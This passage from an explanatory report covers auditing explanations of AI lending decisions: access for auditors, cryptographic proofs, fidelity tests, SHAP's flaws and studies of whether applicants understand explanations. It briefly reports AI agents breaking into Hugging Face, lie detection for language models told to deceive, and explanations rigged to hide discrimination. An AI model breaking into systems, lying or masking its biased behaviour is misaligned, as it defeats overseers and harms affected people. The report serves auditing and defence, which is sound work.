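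Regions tend to shrink as the number of inputs grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an artificial data set in which, for some cases, any weighted-sum explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region that holds at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. With 14 inputs that is about one case in 1.6 million, and an image has thousands of inputs. The problem is less severe for tables with few columns. The researchers accept that Anchors can explain such data in a way an auditor can check, and the lender's rule uses only three inputs.

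The lower bound also describes only the worst case, so a particular lender's explanations may be easier to check than it suggests. The definition doesn't cover methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, because it isn't clear what region or simple rule their explanations would correspond to. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether anyone could verify a SHAP chart from decisions and explanations alone. An explanation that matches the model throughout its region can still mislead people in other ways.

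Most importantly, the bounds apply to auditors who can't choose their own cases. An auditor who can query the system can make up cases inside the region instead of waiting for real ones. By Yadav and colleagues' formula for checking Anchors, about 740 queries are enough to estimate how often the stated rule holds to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The provider still has to answer the queries honestly, and the made-up cases have to resemble real applicants, so the auditor needs to know something about who applies.

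Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users will never be able to guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could do so. This seems right for complex models with many inputs. But users can still prove an explanation false. The refused applicant could do this by comparing her letter with the result of her neighbour, who had also missed a payment.

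### Access, queries and computing power

An auditor who can't get everything needs to know what to prioritize. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits, varying the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power. The auditor was a small neural network that learned the task from examples with known answers, and its size represented computing power. Access ranged from the final output, to scores or word probabilities, to increasing numbers of the model's internal layers.

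| | Fairness | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in the model's average output? | Does the reported answer belong to this query, or did the developer take it from another input? | Did the language model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
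| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 replies from each model |
| Size of the auditor's network | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

When an auditor with a fairly large network estimates fairness, making more queries could reduce the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the necessary information and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

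For falsified answers, Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor rated a falsified answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the model's yes or no stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or parameters. The developer had chosen each false answer to look plausible, and a bare "no" doesn't reveal which input produced it. Seeing the score raised the average by 0.08. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05, probably because that layer retains the most information about the input. Beyond about 100 queries per model, further queries helped little. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, so the auditor would still have made many mistakes.

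For detecting lies, nearly all the benefit of access came from the first internal layer the auditor could see, which raised the score by 0.13 on average. An auditor with that layer and 100 replies scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one with 3,000 replies and no internal layers. An auditor with both the layer and 3,000 replies scored 0.98. But these auditors had learned from models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and only 0.67 on kinds they hadn't seen before, and more access made the results worse for some of the unfamiliar kinds.

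None of the three tasks was an explanation audit, so how the results apply to one can only be inferred. Estimating what share of 5,000 refusal letters give a false reason resembles the fairness task, because the answer is an average over many cases, so an auditor could reasonably accept less access to the model in exchange for more letters and reruns. Checking that the lender's answers come from the model in use resembles the task with falsified answers, so unlimited queries are no substitute for access. The lie-detection results may not carry over to the explanations a language model gives for its own answers, because a model can misdescribe its reasoning without lying. The poor results on unfamiliar lies are another reason for caution.

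Unlike real auditors, the simulated ones could also learn from hundreds of models or thousands of replies for which the researchers knew the truth. The small classifiers had only five inputs. The particular numbers therefore shouldn't go into a contract, but the method could help a regulator decide what to require for a given kind of audit.

### Inspecting a secret model

When a provider won't release its model, the auditor can work on the provider's premises and machines, with full access to the model but without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person.

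An on-site visit can still be shallow. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers from the evaluator METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An auditor of explanations should try to negotiate better terms on all three points. The right to run the system is especially important because, as the Houston case showed, access to code alone may not let an expert reproduce a result.

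Remote access is cheaper than on-site access. A provider can let the auditor test the model's internals through an interface that doesn't reveal the parameters, or supply a mock model and mock data on which the auditor develops tests for the provider to run on the real ones. Casper and colleagues warn that some harmless-looking outputs would allow an auditor to reconstruct the parameters, while sharing a small part of the parameters may be safe. They suggest a procedure in which a provider can object to a particular request and someone adjudicates. Without such a procedure, the provider alone decides what is too sensitive to test. If the provider runs the tests itself, the auditor also has to trust the results.

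Confidentiality terms can deal with much of the remaining risk. Financial auditors see their clients' secrets under non-disclosure clauses, written terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. American regulators can act against auditors who misuse what they learn. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of large online platforms to ensure "an adequate level of confidentiality and professional secrecy". Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly hire them.

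The audit contract should protect the model's confidential details without hiding the findings. An auditor can promise not to publish the weight that a lender gives to savings, but shouldn't promise to conceal that the lender's refusal letters give false reasons. The contract should specify who may redact the report and on what grounds. It should also let the auditor report what access the lender gave and refused, so that readers can tell how thorough the audit was.

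### Cryptographic proof

An inspection shows what the model was like on the day of the visit, and the lender could replace it the next morning. Cryptography offers a way to check every explanation without revealing the model to anyone. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built such a system for LIME. If a lender used it, it would work like this:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The code reveals nothing about them, but the lender can't later substitute a different model that matches it.
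2. The applicant submits her data and a random number. LIME has to try the model on a set of similar cases, and the system picks these by combining her number with one that the lender committed to earlier, so neither side can choose convenient cases.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it.
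4. Software belonging to the applicant or an auditor checks the proof against the commitment.

If the check succeeds, the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The check prevents the lender from using one model for decisions and a fairer-looking one for explanations, and from adjusting LIME's settings from case to case until the chart looks harmless.

On three standard data sets, two of them about credit, producing a proof for a neural network took up to about a minute and a half on a large server. Checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes, small enough to email. A variant that first looks for the nearest case with a different result, and explains the model's behaviour there, took almost five minutes. A lender could wait that long for a loan decision. But the networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests, which combine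 the votes of many decision trees, had only five or six trees, so these times don't show how long a proof would take for a large commercial model.

Work on larger models has so far concentrated on outputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system for proving that an answer came from a committed model, and implements it for a large language model. An auditor could use such proofs to check that the answers to their queries came from the committed model and weren't substituted. But the proofs don't cover explanations.

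A valid proof also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. LIME may describe the model badly even when the lender runs it correctly, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. They write that preventing this requires a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds a model from many small decision trees. It lets a company prove that its model came from a particular data set through the stated training procedure, without revealing the data or the model. An auditor would still have to check the quality of the data.

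The auditor also has to check the data entered into the system and the explanation the applicant receives. If the lender entered the applicant's income wrongly, the system will produce a valid proof of an explanation based on the wrong income. If an employee then writes the refusal letter by hand, the applicant may never see the explanation that the proof covers.

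## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Many explanations are harder to check than the adequate refusal letter, which an auditor can check with a few reruns. Suppose the lender replaced its three-line rule with a neural network that uses 30 inputs, and sent each refused applicant a chart of the five inputs that mattered most. No single rerun could show whether the chart is right, so the auditor would need several tests, starting with the easiest.

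### Repeating the explanation

The auditor can begin by running the explanation method 20 times on the same decision, without changing the file or the model, and counting how often the same input ranks first. Many methods test the model on a random sample of altered files, so the result can change from one run to the next. If savings rank first in 11 runs and income in nine, the ranking in the applicant's chart depended partly on chance. A larger sample often makes the ranking stable, but if it doesn't, the lender shouldn't send the chart.

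The order can also change when the lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with inputs that rise and fall together, as income and rent might. If two such inputs have equal effects, any model that ranks one higher has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks the other higher. In the paper's experiments, SHAP's order for such pairs flipped close to half the time. Even if the order flips after retraining, each chart may still be true of its own model. But the applicant shouldn't read the order as a fact about what makes a good borrower, and the auditor can't apply last year's test results to this year's model.

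### Changing the file slightly

Near-identical applicants should receive near-identical explanations. To test this, the auditor changes an applicant's file by amounts too small to matter, such as ten euros in savings, and records the largest resulting change in the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, formally defines this measure, called max-sensitivity, as the greatest distance between the original explanation and the explanation of any case within a chosen radius. In a typical failure, the main reason shown in the chart switches from income to savings although the model's score has barely changed.

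Some changes in an explanation are correct. If an applicant's savings go from 9,995 to 10,005 euros, the lender's rule gives a different result, so the explanation has to change too. The auditor should therefore leave pairs of cases that fall on opposite sides of a cut-off out of the stability test. A stable explanation can also be false. The original refusal letter would give the missed payment as the reason every time, even if the applicant's savings changed by ten euros.

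### Changing the inputs named as important

If the chart ranks the inputs correctly, changing those at the top should move the score more than changing those at the bottom. The auditor can replace the top five inputs and measure how far the score moves, then replace all the others instead and check whether the score stays roughly the same. Replacing five random inputs gives a benchmark for the first test.

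A more exact measure, infidelity, compares the change in score that an explanation implies with the actual change. Suppose the chart implies that clearing the missed payment would add 12 points to the applicant's score, but the score rises by only 2 when the auditor reruns the model with that change. The difference is 10 points, or 100 when squared. Infidelity is the average of these squared differences over many changes, so lower is better. The result depends on which changes the auditor tries, so they should choose ones that applicants might make.

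This test goes wrong when the auditor changes only one input at a time. The refused applicant's income and missed payment would then both look irrelevant, so the auditor should also change inputs in pairs.

The result also depends on which value the auditor substitutes for the original. If the applicant's savings are set to zero, she is still refused and savings look unimportant, but if she is given another customer's 15,000 euros, she is approved. Some substitutions create implausible applicants, such as a full-time student with a surgeon's salary. A network may respond oddly to such a file because nothing like it was in the training data, and the auditor could mistake this response for evidence that the changed value is important.

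Researchers have a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They remove the supposedly important inputs from the data, train a new model, and check whether its accuracy falls further than after random removals. This avoids testing a model on files unlike those it was trained on, but every test requires new training and examines the new model rather than the one used to refuse the applicant. For individual decisions, an auditor will usually do better to replace the inputs with values from real applicants with similar files.

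### Randomising the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a cruder test in 2018. The tester replaces the numbers a network has learned with random ones and generates a new explanation. If the new explanation closely resembles the old one, the old one can't have depended on what the network had learned. In a variant, the tester compares the original explanation with one from a model trained on data with shuffled outcomes.

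Two methods for explaining image classifiers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the test. Their pictures looked convincing because they largely traced outlines already in the image. Sarpong and Commey list published results for many methods but not for LIME or the common versions of SHAP, so a lender that uses these should run the test itself. Passing the test proves little, since a method that produced random numbers would also pass.

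The test also works on the invented lender's letters. The auditor could randomly assign refusals to a batch of files and give them to the employee who picks the reasons. If the employee still writes "you missed a payment" whenever a file shows a missed payment, the letters describe what is in the files rather than the rule the lender uses to decide.

A stricter check is to test the method on a model whose reasons the auditor already knows. The auditor could train a copy of the lender's network on records altered so that every application filed on a Tuesday was refused, then confirm that the copy learned this rule. If the method's explanation of a Tuesday refusal leaves out the day, the method fails. A method that passes might still miss subtler patterns.

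### Comparing methods

The auditor can also explain the same decision with several methods, but these often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Christoph Molnar, who writes textbooks on interpretable models, had a better experience. He writes in his post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* that different methods usually gave him a coherent picture of a model, although he calls his examples anecdotal.

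Methods that disagree may all be correct, because they may answer different questions. In the case of the refused loan, even two correct answers from the same method differed widely. If one of the methods is wrong, the disagreement doesn't show which. Methods can also agree because they share a faulty assumption, so agreement isn't proof that they are right.

### The Shapley value of a missed payment

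SHAP is named after the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's result and another person's result among the model's inputs. The choice of that other person, known as the baseline or reference, has a large effect on the explanation.

An auditor can start with the approved file of a customer who meets all three of the lender's conditions and replace her values with the refused applicant's one at a time until the approval turns into a refusal. The three inputs can be replaced in six possible orders, and an input's Shapley value is the fraction of those orders in which replacing it causes the refusal. The auditor then repeats the calculation for a customer who has the income and the clean record but not the savings.

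| Order of replacement | Turns the result, against a customer who meets all three conditions | Turns the result, against a customer who meets only the income and payment conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Savings, income, payments | Income | Income |
| Savings, payments, income | Payments | Payments |
| Income, savings, payments | Savings | Income |
| Income, payments, savings | Savings | Income |
| Payments, savings, income | Savings | Payments |
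| Payments, income, savings | Savings | Payments |
| **Resulting shares** | **Savings 2/3, income 1/6, payments 1/6** | **Savings 0, income 1/2, payments 1/2** |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For input i,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the result when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference customer's, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both other inputs, and 1/6 if it contains one. Against the customer who meets all three conditions, savings get 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−1) = −2/3. The minus sign means that savings pushed the result towards refusal.

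Both sets of shares are correct. In practice, SHAP averages over a group of reference people. If the lender used these two customers, each input would get exactly 1/3. If it used the neighbour, who had savings of 12,000 euros and a missed payment like hers, savings would get the entire share. An applicant could receive any of four correct charts, and a lender that didn't want to discuss its savings limit could pick the one that gives savings a share of zero.

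She can't learn from any of the four that another 500 euros in savings would have been enough. The shares would be the same if she had no savings, because the calculation only replaces her value with the reference customer's, without testing the values in between.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that dependence on the reference is a failure only if someone hides the choice or presents the result as the only correct one. This is reasonable for researchers, who can rerun the method with another reference. An applicant can't. An auditor should require the lender to disclose:

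- whether the chart explains the decision or an underlying score
- whom the method compares the applicant with, and why
- how it fills in a missing input, in particular whether it allows combinations that never occur together
- whether the shares are exact or estimated, and from how many samples
- at least one change that would have reversed the decision, confirmed by a rerun

The first four belong in the audit file and in the reply to anyone who asks. The last belongs in the letter.

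### The FDA authors' framework and the mammograms

*Evaluating Explainability*, a paper by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, puts tests like these in order. The first is for consistency (the paper's word for stability), the second for plausibility (agreement with what an expert would point to), and the third for fidelity. To save doctors' time, only explanations that pass all three go on to a study of usefulness, in which doctors do their work with and without them.

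The researchers tried the first three criteria on a network that finds lesions in mammograms. They used 150 synthetic images, half of which contained one lesion, so they knew where each lesion was. The network had been trained on lesions with a radius of 7 millimetres, and they tested it on lesions of 5 millimetres, which are harder to find. Two methods produced heatmaps of the regions that supposedly mattered to the network's output. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see what each contributes, while Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns of activity inside it.

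To test consistency, the researchers varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images. The heatmaps changed noticeably, though the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM did much better than Eigen CAM on plausibility, because its hottest region overlapped more with the lesion. It also did better on fidelity, because masking the region it highlighted made the network less accurate, whereas masking Eigen CAM's region made little difference. Eigen CAM's heatmaps did change when the network or image was disturbed, so a tester who looked only at the heatmaps might have passed both methods.

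The masking result is good evidence against Eigen CAM for this network, though one of the paper's illustrations is less convincing. When the researchers masked the hottest region, the heatmap changed a great deal while the network's prediction stayed the same. They count this as a sign of higher fidelity, but it could equally mean that the region never mattered to the prediction.

### Why plausibility is not fidelity

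The researchers describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image. A correct heatmap would highlight the background, even though this would look absurd to a radiologist. If the heatmap highlighted the lungs instead, it would look sensible but hide the fault.

Auditors should therefore test an explanation's fidelity before judging its plausibility. An auditor who rejected implausible explanations first would throw away the correct heatmap and never learn about the background. If an explanation passes the fidelity test but still looks wrong to an expert, the model probably needs attention. If it fails, the auditor should report it as false, even if experts find it convincing.

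Even with synthetic images, where an auditor knows the lesion's location and can judge whether an explanation is plausible, the auditor still doesn't know what the network used to find the lesion. A score for overlap with an expert's markings therefore can't replace a fidelity test, even if a provider calls that score accuracy.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can safely infer from a chart of shares. It considers methods that are both complete and linear, which their designers regard as strengths. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score in the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated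 Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

Suppose a model's only input is savings. If the applicant's score is 40 and the average is 50, completeness forces the share for savings to be −10, whether another 500 euros would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The share describes how she compares with other people, but she wants to know how her score would change if she had more or less in savings.

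The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any two ways the score might respond to a small change in savings, such as rising and falling, there are two models that respond in those ways and give savings exactly the same share. No rule for reading the chart can tell these models apart, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise 70% of the cases in which more savings help, it can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 30% of the cases in which they hurt.

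The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to include these pairs. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and attribution works for them. The theorem also describes the worst case, and attribution might work better on the models that lenders actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tables of data, including one about credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each and tried to infer from the shares whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained, including LIME, did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

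The most useful part for an auditor is the remedy of stating the question precisely and answering it by querying the model directly, although this can take thousands of queries if the question covers many inputs. It is also a good argument for including counterfactuals in refusal letters.

### Relevant inputs with a share of zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP on logical grounds. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee a result whatever the other inputs are. They show that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant input and positive for an irrelevant one.

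A small example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when it is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. The first input alone guarantees this. SHAP compares average outputs:

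- With nothing fixed, the average is 3/4.
- With the first input fixed at 1, it is 1.
- With the second fixed at 1, it is 5/4.
- With both fixed, it is 1.

The first input raises the average by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second input raises the average by 1/2 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The chart would attribute the result entirely to the second input, even though that input had no influence on it.

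*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended such examples beyond yes-or-no inputs, in response to the possible objection that they are artificial. Later work found the same fault in smooth models with continuous inputs. The fault also occurs with the lender's rule. Low savings and low income together guarantee a refusal, and so do low savings and a missed payment. Savings are part of both combinations, yet they get a share of zero when the comparison is with the customer who meets only the income and payment conditions.

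A more serious reply is that SHAP was meant to divide up a difference from an average, not to measure logical relevance, and in the example the second input does affect that average. This defends the arithmetic but concedes that the chart doesn't mean what people usually take it to mean, since few applicants who see "savings: 0" will think it describes an effect relative to an average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had already argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the game-theoretic setup behind these methods doesn't suit the uses people propose for them.

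Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change what it divides. A set of inputs counts as 1 if it guarantees the result and 0 if it doesn't. For the refused applicant, this gives savings 2/3 and the other two inputs 1/6 each, without picking a reference customer. This is an improvement, but she still wouldn't learn about the 500 euros. They also compared their tool's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets. Average agreement on the top few inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from zero for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a simple data set about flowers, so their finding of "essentially no correlation" overstates the disagreement.

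### When an explanation tells people something

Other researchers have tried to work out when attribution can be trusted. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive. It starts with very simple functions, whose explanation is obvious, and uses them to build attributions for complicated models. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a person can rule out after reading an explanation. If someone knows only that the model refused her, many different models would fit that fact. An explanation is informative if it rules out some of the ways those models could treat other cases.

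By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can produce the same shares and still treat any finite sample of other people in any way. SHAP becomes informative if the person knows that the tree has, for example, at most five levels. The same pattern holds for other methods, and Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful explanations of every case are possible only if the model is already simple. A provider can therefore make its explanations more useful by proving a property of its model, such as a limit on how fast the score can change.

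This result also applies to counterfactuals. For an arbitrarily complicated model, the fact that savings of 10,000 euros would have led to approval implies nothing about savings of 10,100. But the definition is a poor guide to what an applicant needs, because under it a fact about one exact case counts for nothing, even if she can reach that case by saving 500 euros. If a letter tells her to save 10,000 euros, the auditor should also rerun her file with 10,100, 11,000 and 15,000, because few people save exactly the stated amount.

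### Scoring methods against the AI Act

A lender choosing among explanation methods might consult the ranking by Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combined the scores according to what they think each article of the EU AI Act requires. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one against the literature. They stress that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods and don't prove compliance.

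Exact SHAP values get 5 out of 5 for including only inputs that influenced the output and 5 for leaving out only those that didn't. They get 3 for completeness, which here means covering the model's whole rationale. Sovrano and colleagues don't count completeness for Article 86, on explaining individual decisions, so SHAP's fidelity score is 1, the maximum. SHAP also gets 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, and its average of 0.8 puts it first.

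The two top marks are hard to defend. In the example with two inputs, the exact values include an input that had no influence on the output and leave out the one that determined it, so they violate both properties. The marks could be defended if "influence" meant influence on an average, but Article 86 concerns a decision about a particular person. The marks also seem inconsistent with the legal analysis by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, who found current methods weakest on correctness. SHAP may well deserve a higher mark than LIME, which got 2 on both properties, but that wouldn't show that its explanations are correct.

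The ranking depends heavily on these marks. If SHAP got 3 instead of 5 on both, its fidelity score would fall to 0.6 and its average to 0.67, just behind Anchors at 0.68. Anchors would then rank first despite having the lowest possible mark for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory under Article 86. They tested how sensitive their results were to the legal weights, but not to the marks. An auditor can use the scheme as a list of properties to ask about, but a lender that cites it to justify sending out SHAP charts still has to show that those charts are true of its own model.

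Exact values are also often unavailable. The straightforward calculation covers every combination of inputs, of which there are eight for the lender's rule and more than a billion for a network with 30 inputs. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees, but for most other models the software estimates the values from a sample, and the top marks don't apply to estimates.

### Deliberately misleading explanations

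A provider may also mislead people deliberately with its explanations, for example to hide that its model relies on ethnic origin. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), reports that researchers have made both SHAP and LIME conceal discriminatory behaviour.

Such deception works because many explanation methods query the model about people who don't exist. Günther and colleagues analyse a case in which two inputs are always equal in the real data. A provider can change the model's outputs for unequal values, and so alter the SHAP shares, without changing any decision about a real person.

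An auditor should look more closely if:

- the model treats artificial files differently from real ones with almost the same values
- the explanation changes sharply when the auditor, and not the provider, picks the reference group or the sample
- the settings differ from case to case and nobody recorded why
- the stated reasons fail on a rerun, and the errors nearly always favour the provider

The first two can also result from ordinary technical weaknesses, so they don't prove intent. The auditor should report that the explanations are false and what the tests showed, and allege deceit only if the development records support it. The auditor can best protect the audit by choosing the method, settings and cases, and by basing the main findings on changes to real applicants' files.

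### Whether explanations are equally true for everyone

A high average pass rate can hide a group that often receives false explanations. Suppose 90% of refused applicants belong to a majority group and 97% of their letters pass the reruns, while only 77% of the minority's letters do. The overall pass rate is 95%, but people in the minority are almost eight times as likely to get a false reason.

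Popoola and Sheppard report earlier research that found lower-quality explanations for demographic minorities. They identify unbalanced data as one cause. A method that fits a simple approximation to similar cases has less data to fit when those cases are few, and the model itself may behave more erratically on them. The survey covers many data sets and definitions of quality, so an auditor can't use it to predict how large the gap will be at a particular lender.

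The auditor should therefore run the fidelity and stability tests separately for each group, and sample enough people from small groups. A random sample of 200 letters would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 10% of applicants, too few to distinguish a 77% pass rate from a 90% one. Drawing 200 letters from each group solves this. If the lender doesn't record group membership, or the law restricts its use, the auditor may be able to compare postcodes or types of employment instead.

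A difference in the content of explanations needs a different response. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two applicants who differ only in their group and both get the loan. The explanations show that the model penalised one more heavily for her debts and gave the other more credit for his income. If the fidelity tests confirm this, the explanations are accurate and the fault is in the model. The auditor should pass the finding to whoever examines the system for discrimination, and make sure the lender doesn't just rewrite the explanations to match.

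## Testing whether people understand the explanation

A true explanation doesn't help an applicant who misunderstands it. After rejecting the false explanations, the auditor has to show the remaining ones to the kind of people who will receive them and find out what those people can do afterwards.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities. An auditor can observe what people do with an explanation, but not what goes on in their heads. Drawing on philosophy, psychology, education research and computer science, they describe six groups of abilities. Applied to the refused loan, these might be:

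| Ability | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|
| Recognise | Say that the lender refused the loan |
| Assess | Notice that the letter counts only one of her two savings accounts |
| Predict | Say whether the lender would approve someone else |
| Intervene | Work out which change would get her the loan |
| Explain | Tell a friend why the lender refused her |
| Design | Write a rule that makes the same decisions |

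The abilities lower in the table tend to be harder, but an explanation doesn't have to produce all of them. A loan applicant needs to predict results, work out what would change hers, spot an error in her file and choose a sensible next step, but she doesn't need to be able to design a loan system. An auditor can set a task for each ability she needs.

People can pass a badly designed task without understanding anything, by guessing or by repeating the letter's own words. Speith and colleagues suggest asking them to rephrase the explanation or to make predictions about a range of new cases. People can also fail a task despite understanding the letter, because they lack the language to explain it. For applicants, tasks that only require choosing an answer are therefore safer than tasks that require writing one.

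Abilities may be only a sign of understanding and not understanding itself, as Speith and colleagues accept. This makes little difference to an audit, because an applicant who reliably chooses the right next step has got what she needed from the letter.

### Ratings and readability scores

Asking people whether they found an explanation clear is much easier than testing whether they understood it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. The answers show how people feel about an explanation, but people can feel good about one that contains no information.

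Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, found that empty explanations can make people feel they understand a system. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Eight of the ten who read the empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those who read the real ones and two of those who read none. Reported trust was also similar for the empty and real explanations. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

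Each group had only ten people, so these differences could be partly chance, and all the participants had an IT background. But the differences resemble the result of the older experiment that inspired the study, in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. For a small request, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said it was "because I have to make copies".

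Readability scores have a different weakness, because most formulas count things like the length of words and sentences. The sentence in the lender's original letter has 13 words, while those in the adequate letter average 23, so the false letter would probably be scored as easier to read. The score would also barely change if someone replaced "an income of at least 30,000 euros *and* no missed payments" with "*or* no missed payments", although the applicant would then expect a loan as soon as her record was clean.

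Familiar terms can be just as misleading. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, found in an experiment that people relied on the annual percentage rate to decide which credit product cost less, but understood it poorly. Many assumed that a low rate meant a low total cost and overlooked the effect of the repayment period.

Ratings and readability scores can still show that a letter is insulting or so dense that people stop reading. An auditor can use them to improve a draft before the real test, but shouldn't accept them as evidence that anyone understood it.

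### When seeing the model hides its mistakes

The best-known experiments on this subject are several years old and used a very simple model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on predicting apartment prices, with 3,800 people recruited online. Some participants saw the model's arithmetic, including the 350,000 dollars it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the predictions were the same in nearly every case, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

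In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the arithmetic of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, which supports the case for short, readable models. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's, even though they said they were slightly more confident in their model. On average, they would have done better if they had followed the two-feature model exactly.

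The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's arithmetic corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, produced the same result. People who saw the arithmetic had the information to see why the price was too high, but they may have been too busy with the numbers to notice how odd the apartment was.

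An auditor therefore needs a separate task for each ability that matters, because a loan officer who predicts the system's results perfectly may still approve a result that rests on an obvious mistake.

### Credit decisions and the lender's rule

A more recent experiment, reported in the FCA research note *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), is much closer to the refused loan. The researchers asked 8,860 British adults to imagine that they had applied for a credit card. Each person read five letters and decided whether to accept or challenge the result. One application had been rightly accepted and one rightly rejected. The other three had been wrongly rejected, one because the lender used incorrect data, one because the algorithm relied on a single factor, and one because the algorithm ignored a very high income.

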